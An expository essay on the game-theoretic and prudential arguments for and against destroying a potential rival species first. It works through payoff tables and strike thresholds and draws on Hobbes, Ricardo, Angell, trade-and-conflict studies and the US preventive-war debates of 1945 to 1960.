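# Whether to Destroy a Potential Rival Species First: The Game-Theoretic and Prudential Arguments

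## The decision and the games that model it

Whether to destroy a potential rival before it can do harm is a question of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and of prudence, meaning what serves an agent's own interest. In the version with the highest stakes, one species or civilisation has discovered another that could badly hurt it or wipe it out, now or later. The discoverer cannot be sure what the other wants, and it can strike, hold back or try to cooperate. People have asked much the same question about individuals without a government, nuclear powers and aliens. Much of the reasoning carries over because it depends only on what each side stands to gain or lose and what each believes about the other.

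The prudential arguments concern only whether destroying a rival species would benefit the attacker. The moral objection is separate, since most people would think it monstrous to exterminate thinking beings that had done nothing, even if it were proven to benefit the attacker. The prudential arguments matter even to people who find the moral question easy, because an agent with no scruples may still have good reasons to hold back, and fear may lead even a very scrupulous agent to strike.

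### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A preemptive strike is an attack made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. A preventive strike is an attack made because the other side may become dangerous later, though no attack is imminent. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967, which it launched in the expectation that its neighbours were about to attack together. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq did not yet have a bomb to use. So, in part, was Germany's decision for war in 1914. German leaders thought that Russia was industrialising so fast that they would soon be unable to beat it. (They overestimated how fast.)

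*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report prepared for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, argues that academics who accuse governments of blurring preemption and prevention have trouble separating the two themselves, and that much of the distinction is a moral preference rather than an analytic one. This is partly right, since both kinds of strike rest on the same comparison, between attacking and the risk of being attacked, and imminence comes in degrees. But time does change the decision, because somebody who fears an attack in fifty years, unlike somebody who expects one tomorrow, can usually spend some of those years finding out more.

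The two strikes also tend to rest on different fears, one about what a rival intends and the other about what it could do. When an attack seems imminent, the weapons already exist, and the hard part is telling whether the rival means to use them. When the threat is distant, even the rival's abilities have to be forecast, and its intentions are close to unknowable because it may not have formed them yet. The case for a preventive strike therefore often rests only on the claim that the rival will be able to destroy us and that we cannot count on its never wanting to. That claim is much easier to establish than hostility, and it applies to almost anyone whose power is growing.

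### An example with numbers

Suppose two civilisations, A and B, have found each other, and each must choose whether to strike or wait without knowing what the other will do. Holding back and cooperating both count as waiting, since both leave the rival alive. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one side, counting everything that affects its interests. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

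| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, −10 | −5, −5 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. Striking a rival that was going to wait is slightly worse than peace, because even the winner of a war loses something. If both strike, both suffer badly, but being struck while waiting is worst. The payoff numbers are invented, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter, so multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the analysis.

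Neither side has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the other side does. A does better by waiting if B waits (3 against 2) and by striking if B strikes (−5 against −10). The 5-point gap in the second case is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to strike than to be struck if there is a fight.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria that involve no randomising. In one, both players wait, and in the other, both strike. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. They also call it an assurance game, because each player lacks assurance that the other will wait.

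How sure does A have to be? Let p be the probability that B will strike. Then A's expected payoffs, the averages weighted by probability, are:

- Strike: 2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p
- Wait: 3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p

Striking has the higher expected payoff when 2 − 7p > 3 − 13p, which simplifies to p > 1/6. The strike threshold, the probability of being attacked above which it is better to strike first, is therefore about 17 per cent. With these payoffs, even a civilisation that prefers peace and is 80 per cent confident that its rival will leave it alone does better to attack.

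Comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) does in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the same figure more quickly. Attacking a rival that would have waited loses 1 point here (3 − 2), and waiting for a rival that attacks loses 5 (−5 against −10). Attack becomes the better choice when the odds of being attacked exceed the first loss divided by the second, which here means odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of 1/6. Trade makes peace worth more, and third parties who punish aggressors make a successful strike worth less. Either change increases the loss from a mistaken attack and so raises the threshold. If striking a waiting rival were worth 0 points instead of 2, the threshold would be 3/8, and at −2 points it would be 1/2.

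The model also helps assess the common argument that extinction is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it justifies a strike. If the payoff for being destroyed changes from −10 to −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold for striking does fall to about 1 per cent. But if a war in which both sides strike is nearly as destructive, at −99, then waiting when the rival strikes is only 1 point worse than striking too, and the threshold rises to one half. The badness of being destroyed therefore settles little by itself, because the threshold depends on how much of the disaster a strike would avert.

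### Why war is risk-dominant

One way to choose between two equilibria is to pick the one both players prefer. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a second test, called risk dominance. In a symmetric two-choice game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice has the higher average payoff when the other side is equally likely to make either choice. In the example, if p is one half, striking yields −1.5 on average and waiting yields −3.5, so war is risk-dominant even though both sides prefer peace.

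Two civilisations that trust each other can remain at the peaceful equilibrium indefinitely, so risk dominance does not predict that they will fight. It describes which equilibrium players tend towards when they are unsure what the other will do, and two species that have only just detected each other know almost nothing about each other. Theorists have disagreed about how much weight to give risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten held in 1988 that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the equilibrium that is better for both, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

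Even a small initial fear may feed on itself. Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other expects him to shoot and will therefore shoot first, and so on: "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must." In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two fully rational players could reason their way into a war like this.

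Schelling's answer was that they mostly cannot, at least not by degrees. Suppose both sides know that each has a fixed 10 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or a mistake. With the payoffs above, waiting is still better than striking (1.7 against 1.3). Each side can see that the other will reach the same conclusion, so further layers of suspicion add nothing. If B's chance rises to 20 per cent, striking becomes slightly better for A (0.6 against 0.4). B can work this out too, so B deliberately strikes as well. A 10-point change in one side's reliability has taken the probability of war from modest to certain. To get fear that mounts gradually, Schelling had to add something else, such as people who shoot from nerves, or a warning system that can miss fewer real attacks only by raising more false alarms.

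His result assumes that everyone knows the basic probabilities. That is a big assumption for two neighbouring countries, never mind two species.

### Changing one number

Now suppose striking a waiting rival is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner gets the loser's territory or values never having to worry again.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −10, 4 |
| **A strikes** | 4, −10 | −5, −5 |

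If B waits, A does better by striking (4 against 3). If B strikes, A also does better by striking (−5 against −10). Striking is now a dominant strategy, so there is no threshold to calculate. The only equilibrium is for both to strike and get −5, though both would get 3 if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

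Both games end in war, but fear plays no part in the second. A attacks in the first game only if it thinks that B might attack, but in the second it attacks even if it is certain that B is harmless, and it gains most in that case.

### Which game is it?

Most disputes about striking first are about whether that number is above or below 3. *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) names the two motives. A predatory incentive is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and a preemptive incentive is what it gains by attacking an opponent that is going to attack. The preemptive incentive is 5 in both tables, while the predatory incentive is −1 in the first and +1 in the second.

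The answer matters because the two games have different remedies. In the two-equilibrium game, anything that makes the sides trust each other more can keep the peace, such as talks, inspections, or a long record of leaving each other alone. None of that works in the prisoner's dilemma, because a side that convinces its rival it is peaceful only shows that it would be easy to attack. The only way out is to change the payoffs, by making attack more harmful to the attacker or peace more beneficial. A side that mistakes the prisoner's dilemma for the two-equilibrium game will try to reassure a rival that prefers to attack, while a side that makes the opposite mistake will go to war with a rival that would have been content to wait.

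A war in which both sides attacked is poor evidence of which game they were playing. Two frightened peaceful powers and two predators both end up in the bottom right-hand cell, with −5 each. The games differ in the payoff for attacking a rival that was not going to attack, and neither side receives that payoff when both attack.

Scholars have also debated which game models the "state of nature", life without any government, which the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described as a state of war. John Rawls called it the classical example of a prisoner's dilemma. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues that a close reading of Hobbes's laws of nature supports the assurance game instead. *Why We Can’t All Just Get Along* (2002) takes a position in between, arguing that Hobbes describes "dominators", who play as if in a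 prisoner's dilemma, and "moderates", who play as if in an assurance game, and that conflict arises when the two meet.

The mixed case seems the most realistic of the three. Suppose a dominator has the 4 and a moderate the 2. The dominator strikes regardless, so a moderate that recognises one has to strike as well. A moderate that cannot tell which kind it has met should strike if the chance that it has met a dominator exceeds 1/6. If one civilisation in five were a dominator and nobody could tell the two kinds apart, every moderate would attack every other moderate, and four-fifths of the population would be fighting wars they did not want.

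### What is special about elimination

The two tables are harder to apply than they look, because most conflicts in game theory leave both players alive to play again and elimination does not.

Nobody can undo an extermination or make amends to its victims afterwards, and Schelling thought it unreasonable to deny that a government might take an irrevocable action on a false alarm. Waiting therefore has a value that the tables leave out, because a side that waits can often still strike later. Suppose A puts the chance of attack at 1/4. This is above the threshold, and striking now is worth 0.25 while waiting is worth −0.25. But suppose A could first find out for certain what B will do, and still act in time. One time in four it would end up in a war at −5, and three times in four it would have peace at 3, for an average of 1, which is better than either original option. The argument fails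 if the delay lets the rival become too strong to fight, so a defender of preventive strikes has to show that the chance to act is closing.

Elimination also ends all future dealings. Two sides that expect to meet many times can keep the peace even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish an attack by refusing to cooperate later. A destroyed rival cannot punish its attacker, nor can it trade, share knowledge or help against a common danger. The payoff of 3 for peace therefore has to include the value of all future cooperation, discounted for the risk that the peace breaks down.

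The attack may also fail, leaving a survivor with good reason to retaliate and to distrust any later promise. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma table, a surprise attack succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to the ordinary war worth −5. Attacking a waiting rival is then worth 4q − 5(1 − q), or 9q − 5, which exceeds the 3 from peace only if q is above 8/9. Below that, striking is no longer dominant and the game again has two equilibria. If both sides have an 80 per cent chance of success, attacking a waiting rival is worth 2.2 and being attacked while waiting is worth −9, so the strike threshold returns to exactly 1/6.

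Schelling concludes from the same reasoning that a side can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system. He compares the two sides to business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their shared vault; if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

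## Hobbes on fear and Ricardo on trade, 1651 to 1914

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described how people who want peace can end up attacking each other. His argument starts from a rough equality of power. He knew that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he thought that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. People who are about equally able are also about equally hopeful of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies.

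In Hobbes's account, someone who plants a field and builds a house must expect others to band together and take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty. The invaders then face the same danger from the next group. Hobbes called the resulting distrust "diffidence" and thought the most reasonable response was "anticipation", or mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody else is strong enough to be a danger. In modern terms this is a preventive policy, and a very demanding one, since it requires no sign of an attack and ends only when nobody is left to fear.

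Hobbes also explained why peaceable people would have to join in. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be content within modest limits, but Hobbes thought they would not last long if they only defended themselves while the conquerors kept growing. A moderate in the mixed population of dominators and moderates attacked strangers because it could not tell which kind it had met. Hobbes's version is harsher, because a moderate has to expand even if it knows who the dominators are.

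Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, sometimes over a word or a smile. In the payoff tables, competition and glory raise the payoff for attacking a rival that would have waited, while diffidence raises p, the probability that the other side will strike. Two species that have just met may have nothing to compete for and no reputations to defend, but they can still deeply distrust each other, even if neither bears any ill will.

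### A remedy that two species cannot use

In the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes's first rule of reason is to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and to go to war only where there is no such hope. He also argues that people should give up their unlimited freedom to do whatever they think will protect them, provided that others do so too.

One side has to carry out its part of an agreement first. Hobbes held that without a common power to force both sides to comply, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void, and whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". A government solves this by punishing those who break their word, which makes it safe for everyone else to keep theirs.

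Two species have no government above them, and it is hard to see how they could create one. A million people can set up a state stronger than any one of them, but when there are only two parties, an enforcer strong enough to compel both has to come from outside. Hobbes also thought that nobody can make an agreement with "brute beasts", because they do not understand human speech and so cannot accept an offer. Until one species learns the other's language, the two cannot make even an unenforced promise, which Hobbes considered worthless.

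Hobbes himself supplied several of the weak points in this argument. In the eleventh chapter, he says that fear of oppression disposes a man "to anticipate or to seek aid by society", so seeking allies is an alternative to striking first where allies are available. He also held that suspicion cancels an agreement only if it rests on something that happened after the agreement was made, so a party that signed a treaty with a powerful neighbour could not later cancel it merely because the neighbour was powerful.

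Hobbes's best historical example only partly supports his argument. He doubted that the whole world had ever been in a war of all against all, so he pointed to kings, who have no common power over them and stand like gladiators, with weapons pointed, forts on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. But he conceded that this does not produce the misery he describes among individuals, because kings protect the industry of their subjects. The lack of a common power is therefore not enough to cause that misery. One reason may be that a kingdom, unlike a man, never has to sleep, and a single attack rarely destroys it. A species that a rival could wipe out in one attack is more like a man than a kingdom in this respect.

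The premise of equality may fail too. In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that the creatures would hold their possessions only by human permission. In the payoff table, if the weaker side can do no harm, the stronger side no longer risks the −10, so fear neither motivates a strike nor deters one. Hume compared the situation to that of the Europeans in America, whose superiority tempted them to see the inhabitants as such creatures and to throw off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity".

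A weak species facing a strong and unscrupulous one therefore needs some other way to make itself worth sparing.

### Trade with a partner that is worse at everything

The best-known candidate is trade. Montesquieu (1748), in *The Spirit of the Laws*, wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. He did not think commerce made people kind, and observed that in countries where everyone thinks about trade, people do even the smallest favours for money. His argument could therefore apply to two species that feel nothing for each other.

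Even a far more capable species could have a reason to buy from a less capable one. In *On Foreign Trade*, the economist David Ricardo (1817) showed why with an example in which Portugal is better than England at making both of the goods they trade. The table shows how many workers each country needs to make one lot (a fixed quantity) of each good in a year.

| | One lot of cloth | One lot of wine |
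|---|---|---|
| **England** | 100 | 120 |
| **Portugal** | 90 | 80 |

The important quantity is how much of one good a country gives up to make the other. To make one unit of cloth, England uses 100 workers who could have made 5/6 of a unit of wine. Portugal uses 90 workers who could have made 9/8 of a unit of wine. England therefore gives up less wine to make cloth, even though it needs more workers. Economists say that England has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make cloth than Portugal does, and that Portugal has one in wine.

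Suppose England has 220 workers and Portugal has 170, which is just enough for each to make one lot of each good alone. (The workforces are an addition to Ricardo's numbers.) If each country makes only the good in which it has a comparative advantage, England makes 2.2 lots of cloth and Portugal makes 2.125 lots of wine. They then exchange one lot of cloth for one lot of wine:

| | Without trade | With trade |
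|---|---|---|
| **England** | 1 cloth, 1 wine | 1.2 cloth, 1 wine |
| **Portugal** | 1 cloth, 1 wine | 1 cloth, 1.125 wine |

Both countries end up with everything they had before and something extra, without working any harder. Both gain at any price between 5/6 and 9/8 of a lot of wine for a lot of cloth, not only at one for one.

### What trade does to the strike threshold

In the running example, peace was worth 3 to each side, and striking a waiting rival was worth 2. Suppose trade adds 6 points to the value of peace for each side.

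| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 9, 9 | −10, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, −10 | −5, −5 |

Striking is still worth 2 − 7p to A on average, but waiting is now worth 9(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 19p. Striking is better when 2 − 7p > 9 − 19p, or p > 7/12, so the strike threshold has risen from about 17 per cent to about 58 per cent. Peace is now risk-dominant as well. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to strike or wait, both will wait, because at p = 1/2 waiting is worth −0.5 and striking −1.5.

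Unlike talks and inspections, trade can also help against a predator. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where striking a waiting rival was worth 4, A prefers to leave a harmless B alone once peace is worth 9. The threshold is then 1/2.

Ricardo's theory implies that trade yields some gain whenever relative costs differ, but that gain may be tiny.

### When trade is worth more than conquest

Most of the gains from trade lie in the future, so they deter an attack only if the attacker cares about the future and expects the trade to last. Suppose the trade is worth 0.3 points a year. If A counts each year at 95 per cent of the year before, the whole stream is worth 0.3/0.05, or 6 points. At 80 per cent, it is worth only 1.5 points, which makes peace worth 4.5 and lowers the threshold to 1/3. A could discount the future more steeply because it is impatient or because it believes the trade will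 probably end soon. In the second case, even a flourishing trade today gives little protection against attack.

The trade also has to be big enough to matter, and a large gap in ability shrinks it. Suppose English workers were a thousand times less productive than in Ricardo's example, so that a unit of cloth took 100,000 of them and a unit of wine 120,000. Relative costs are unchanged, so England still has a comparative advantage in cloth, and both countries still gain by trading one unit for the other. But the 220 English workers in his example now produce only a thousandth as much. Portugal's saving from the trade falls from the labour of ten workers to a hundredth of the labour of one, which would hardly cover the cost of shipping.

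Ricardo's example of England trading cloth for Portuguese wine works only because each country's capital and labour stay at home. He admitted that if capital could move freely, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if both goods were made in Portugal. He thought capital stayed in England because people worry about money they cannot watch and dislike leaving their own country. A species with no such reluctance could send its own workers and machines wherever conditions were best, including the land where its trading partner used to live, which would be as fertile as before.

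Even a profitable trade may not last. Ricardo noted that if England discovered a better way of making wine, and it became more profitable to make its own than to import it, Portugal's wine exports would stop. Similarly, a species that quickly learns whatever its trading partner knows may soon have no reason to trade with it.

Trade also brings back Hobbes's problem of going first, since whoever ships first may get nothing in return. Two wary species could reduce this risk by starting with very small exchanges, so that neither would gain much by cheating. But small exchanges would not stop one species from using the trade to learn where the other lives and how it defends itself.

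Seizing a partner's goods or resources may be worth more than trading with it, even if the trade is large and durable. In the running example, striking would be dominant again despite the trade if taking B's territory gave A more than 7 points on top of the 2 it already gets for striking.

The British writer Norman Angell (1910), in *The Great Illusion*, gave the most famous argument that such seizures are no longer profitable. He argued that modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, so an invader that confiscated property would set off a financial collapse that also hurt its own economy. The only sensible policy for a conqueror was to leave the wealth with its owners, which meant gaining nothing. Angell claimed that no ordinary German became any richer when Germany annexed Alsace and Schleswig-Holstein.

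Angell supported this with the prices of government bonds. Belgium's 3 per cent bonds sold at 96 and those of heavily armed Germany at 82. Norway's 3.5 per cent bonds sold at 102 and Russia's at 81. He inferred that investors thought the wealth of small, weak states was safe from confiscation. The evidence is suggestive, but a bond's price also reflects how much a government has borrowed and how likely it is to repay, and a big army can make both worse. Angell conceded that investors were not betting on the small states' political independence, and wrote that nobody would take heavy odds on Holland if Germany seriously threatened it.

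Angell's argument about conquest applies badly to extermination. He argued that a conqueror gains nothing because the inhabitants keep their property, but an exterminator leaves no inhabitants to keep it. Angell considered the destruction of a conquered population and dismissed it as "not practicable" and, because the conqueror would be destroying its own market, "commercially suicidal". But a species with better weapons might find it practicable, and losing a market is suicidal only if the market was worth a great deal. The economist J. H. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, noted that Angell limited his theory to nations that the industrial revolution had completely transformed. Two species with no banks or currency in common are far outside that limit.

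### The war of 1914

Four years after Angell's book, Germany and Britain went to war, although each was among the other's most important trading partners. People have treated this as a refutation of Angell ever since. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* calls this a misreading, because Angell claimed that war was irrational, not impossible. In his preface of October 1913, he described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile".

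The defence is fair, but it weakens Angell's position, because no war could refute the claim that war is irrational. The outbreak of war in 1914 does refute the more hopeful view that heavy trade is enough to keep the peace. In the running example, trade raises the threshold only to 7/12, and leaders who think war is coming anyway will still want to fight it on the best terms they can get. The German leaders who feared Russia's growing industry reasoned roughly this way. Angell could also reply that his remedy was never tried, since he thought peace depended on people generally realising that conquest was futile, and in 1914 they had not.

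### Statistical studies of trade and war

Nobody can tell from one war how many others trade prevented, so political scientists have compared many pairs of countries, year by year, to see whether pairs that trade more have fewer militarised disputes. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, used data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded, against recent critics including Katherine Barbieri, that trade does reduce the chance of a dispute. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, allowed for shared borders, types of government, relative power and alliances, and found that low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely but extensive interdependence made them more likely. Interdependence had no effect on full-scale wars. Baum and Beck (2000), in *Trade and Conflict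 in the Cold War Era*, also found a nonlinear relationship, with more trade sometimes going with peace and sometimes with conflict.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from how the two camps measured trade. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by the size of each economy, while Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. An almost closed economy that does what little trade it has with one neighbour looks very dependent on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure, but hardly dependent by Oneal and Russett's. Oneal and Russett's measure seems closer to what Montesquieu had in mind, because it reflects how much a country would lose if the trade stopped.

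Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon raised a more serious objection, to which Oneal and Russett (2001) replied in *Clear and clean*. Pairs of countries differ in lasting ways, such as old grudges, that may affect both trade and war. When Green and his co-authors compared each pair only with itself at other times, they found that trade no longer made a significant difference. But this method leaves out pairs that never had a dispute, even if trade kept them at peace.

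Neither approach fully deals with the possibility that peace causes trade. Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner tried to address this in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, which covers 1962 to 2014. Air freight became much cheaper over those decades, and geography, not politics, made this help some pairs of countries far more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheap air freight made little difference to them. If pairs like Lithuania and Iraq traded more and fought less because air freight became cheaper, friendlier politics is unlikely to be the explanation.

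The most recent assessment is *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It reports that a doubling of trade between two countries cut their probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent, with the biggest effects in East and Southeast Asia. More trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. The researchers got the same result when they separately examined the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Meissner co-wrote both the study and the assessment, so this is not an independent review. Cheap flights also carry tourists, students and diplomats as well as goods, so some of the effect may come from contact between people.

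A 30 per cent reduction is large for foreign policy but less comforting if the danger is extinction. Suppose two countries have a 2 per cent chance of a conflict each year, and a doubling of trade lowers it to 1.4 per cent. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of at least one conflict in a century falls only from 87 per cent to 76 per cent. Countries usually survive their conflicts and go back to trading, but a species facing a rival that could exterminate it might not survive the first one. These studies provide little evidence about that case, because few of the governments in them could have hoped to wipe out a trading partner with impunity.

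CSIS also accepts an old objection to Montesquieu, that one side can use the other's dependence as a weapon. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country can coerce a partner that needs the trade more than it does, and Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 is a recent example. CSIS answers that trade still reduces conflict on average, but that is little help to a side that expects to be cut off. Suppose A puts the chance that B will attack at one in four. While A expects the trade to continue, waiting is worth 4.25 and striking 0.25. Once A expects the trade to stop, the value of peace falls back from 9 to 3 and waiting is worth −0.25. Striking is still worth 0.25, so A does better to attack, even if trade has not yet stopped.

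## The case for preventive nuclear war and its rejection, 1945 to 1960

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and almost everyone expected the Soviet Union to build its own. The United States distrusted the Soviet Union, and some serious people argued for using the advantage while it lasted. Their proposals are probably the closest historical parallel to the decision about a rival species, although the advocates wanted to disarm or defeat the Soviet Union, not to exterminate its people.

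### Russell's ultimatum

The most surprising of them was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War. Russell wanted a world government with control of the most powerful weapons, which is Hobbes's remedy applied to states. He proposed that Western countries form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join on terms that included international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. In a speech in December 1947, he said he thought the Russians would give in, and that if they did not, the world might survive the resulting war, provided it came soon.

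*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) counts more than a dozen public statements by Russell about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. None called for an unconditional attack, and until 1947 Russell generally expected the threat to work. He grew more pessimistic in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union continued to reject the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. That May, in a private letter to Walter Marseille, he still endorsed the ultimatum but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

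This change of forecast changed Russell's argument. While he expected the Soviet Union to give in, the threat was a way to avoid war. Once he expected it to refuse, making the threat amounted to deciding to fight, and he could support that only if he thought a war soon was better than what would happen otherwise. He made that comparison openly in a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948. If Soviet aggression continued, he said, the choices were war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far bloodier war afterwards, or submission. He left out the possibility that two hostile nuclear powers might coexist.

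Some quotations that people use against Russell are misleading. In a September 1945 letter, he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he called the idea "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) cites the letter as evidence that he was arguing for such a war. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He went on to say that he had not advocated a nuclear war, but had wanted to put great pressure on Russia and had thought that war might be necessary if it kept refusing. The Spectator (1996) quotes his reply without this qualification.

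Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's position. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war, while Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, describes what he proposed as a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins replied to Blitz that he did not much care about the label. The Russell scholar Bone records that after Russell made hawkish comments on an American lecture tour in 1950, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn them as incompatible with his presidency of the club.

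Russell also said in 1959 that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to have the bluff called, and this is the point that matters for the prudential question. Issuing a sincere ultimatum means deciding to strike if the other side refuses, so the probability of a strike is the probability of refusal. An ultimatum also gives up surprise, which is a serious loss if the rival already has bombs but a minor one otherwise.

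### Von Neumann and the generals

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, seems to have favored attacking the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. *Passing of a Great Mind*, his obituary in *Life* magazine (Blair, 1957), reports that after the Second World War von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. It quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?"

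American Heritage says this remark appeared in *Life* in 1950, but it seems to have first appeared in von Neumann's obituary. Blair does not name anyone who heard it. The exact words are therefore uncertain, though Blair is clear about von Neumann's general position.

The reasons Blair gives for the remark are political rather than game-theoretic. Von Neumann thought that the world had become too small for independent nations, that world government was inevitable, and that it could never come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Blair also quotes him as saying that war with the Russians was a question not "of whether but when". The joke about one o'clock depends on this premise, because each hour of waiting while the enemy gets stronger makes things worse if war is certain, but may be part of a lasting peace if it is not.

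After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, advocates of preventive war now wanted to destroy its arsenal while it was small. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that, given the order, he could break up Russia's five atomic bomb sites in a week, according to History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006). The Air Force suspended him.

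The proposal also reached President Dwight Eisenhower. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, briefed him on a plan to deliberately bring on war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to seriously threaten the continental United States. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), a paper that applies the lessons of the Cold War to alien civilisations, describes the briefing. Another study from the period dismissed anyone who preferred to rely on retaliation as a "pseudo-moralist".

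Perkins goes further, citing secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks as evidence that the Defense Department advocated preventive war from 1946 to 1950. These plans are weaker evidence than the 1954 briefing, because armed forces plan for many wars that nobody proposes to start.

### Why the American government refused

The government gave its fullest answer in NSC 68, a secret policy paper that State and Defense Department officials wrote for President Harry Truman in April 1950. NSC 68 warned of alarming Soviet ambitions and called for a huge military build-up, but it rejected preventive war, partly because an attack would probably fail. It estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would ruin the allies that the United States was trying to protect.

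NSC 68 also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that even more people abroad would doubt its justice, and that a military victory would do little to settle the contest between the two political systems. These objections are partly moral, but they are also prudential, because a country that shocks its allies may lose them. The paper did accept preemption, and called for American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet blow already on its way had landed.

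Eisenhower took the case for preventive war more seriously than his public statements suggest. In 1953 he wrote privately to his secretary of state that if the cost of an endless arms race threatened to lead to war or dictatorship, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. By the summer of 1954 he was telling reporters that preventive war was impossible and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left people from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. Official policy around the end of that year ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

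In terms of the earlier payoff tables, NSC 68 lowered the estimated probability that a surprise attack would succeed, and Eisenhower lowered the value assigned to success, though neither claimed that the Soviet Union was harmless.

### The inevitability argument

Korhonen sets out the mathematical argument at the core of the case for preventive war. If there is some chance of war every year, war will come eventually. Weapons are becoming more numerous and destructive, so a later war will be worse than an earlier one. It is therefore better to fight now. Korhonen thinks preventive war was a bad idea but calls this logic mathematically sound. However, war is bound to come eventually only if the yearly risk does not fall, or falls slowly enough.

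Suppose that the chance of war is 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of war is about 63 per cent. Now suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade. The total chance of war then grows as follows:

| Years from now | Risk stays at 1% a year | Risk halves every decade |
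|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 17.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 18.2% |

In the right-hand column, the yearly risk of war never falls to zero, yet war never becomes likely, because the risks add up to only 20 percentage points. War is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Even then, war may take a very long time to come. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, war is certain in the end, but the chance of it within a million years is only about 13 per cent.

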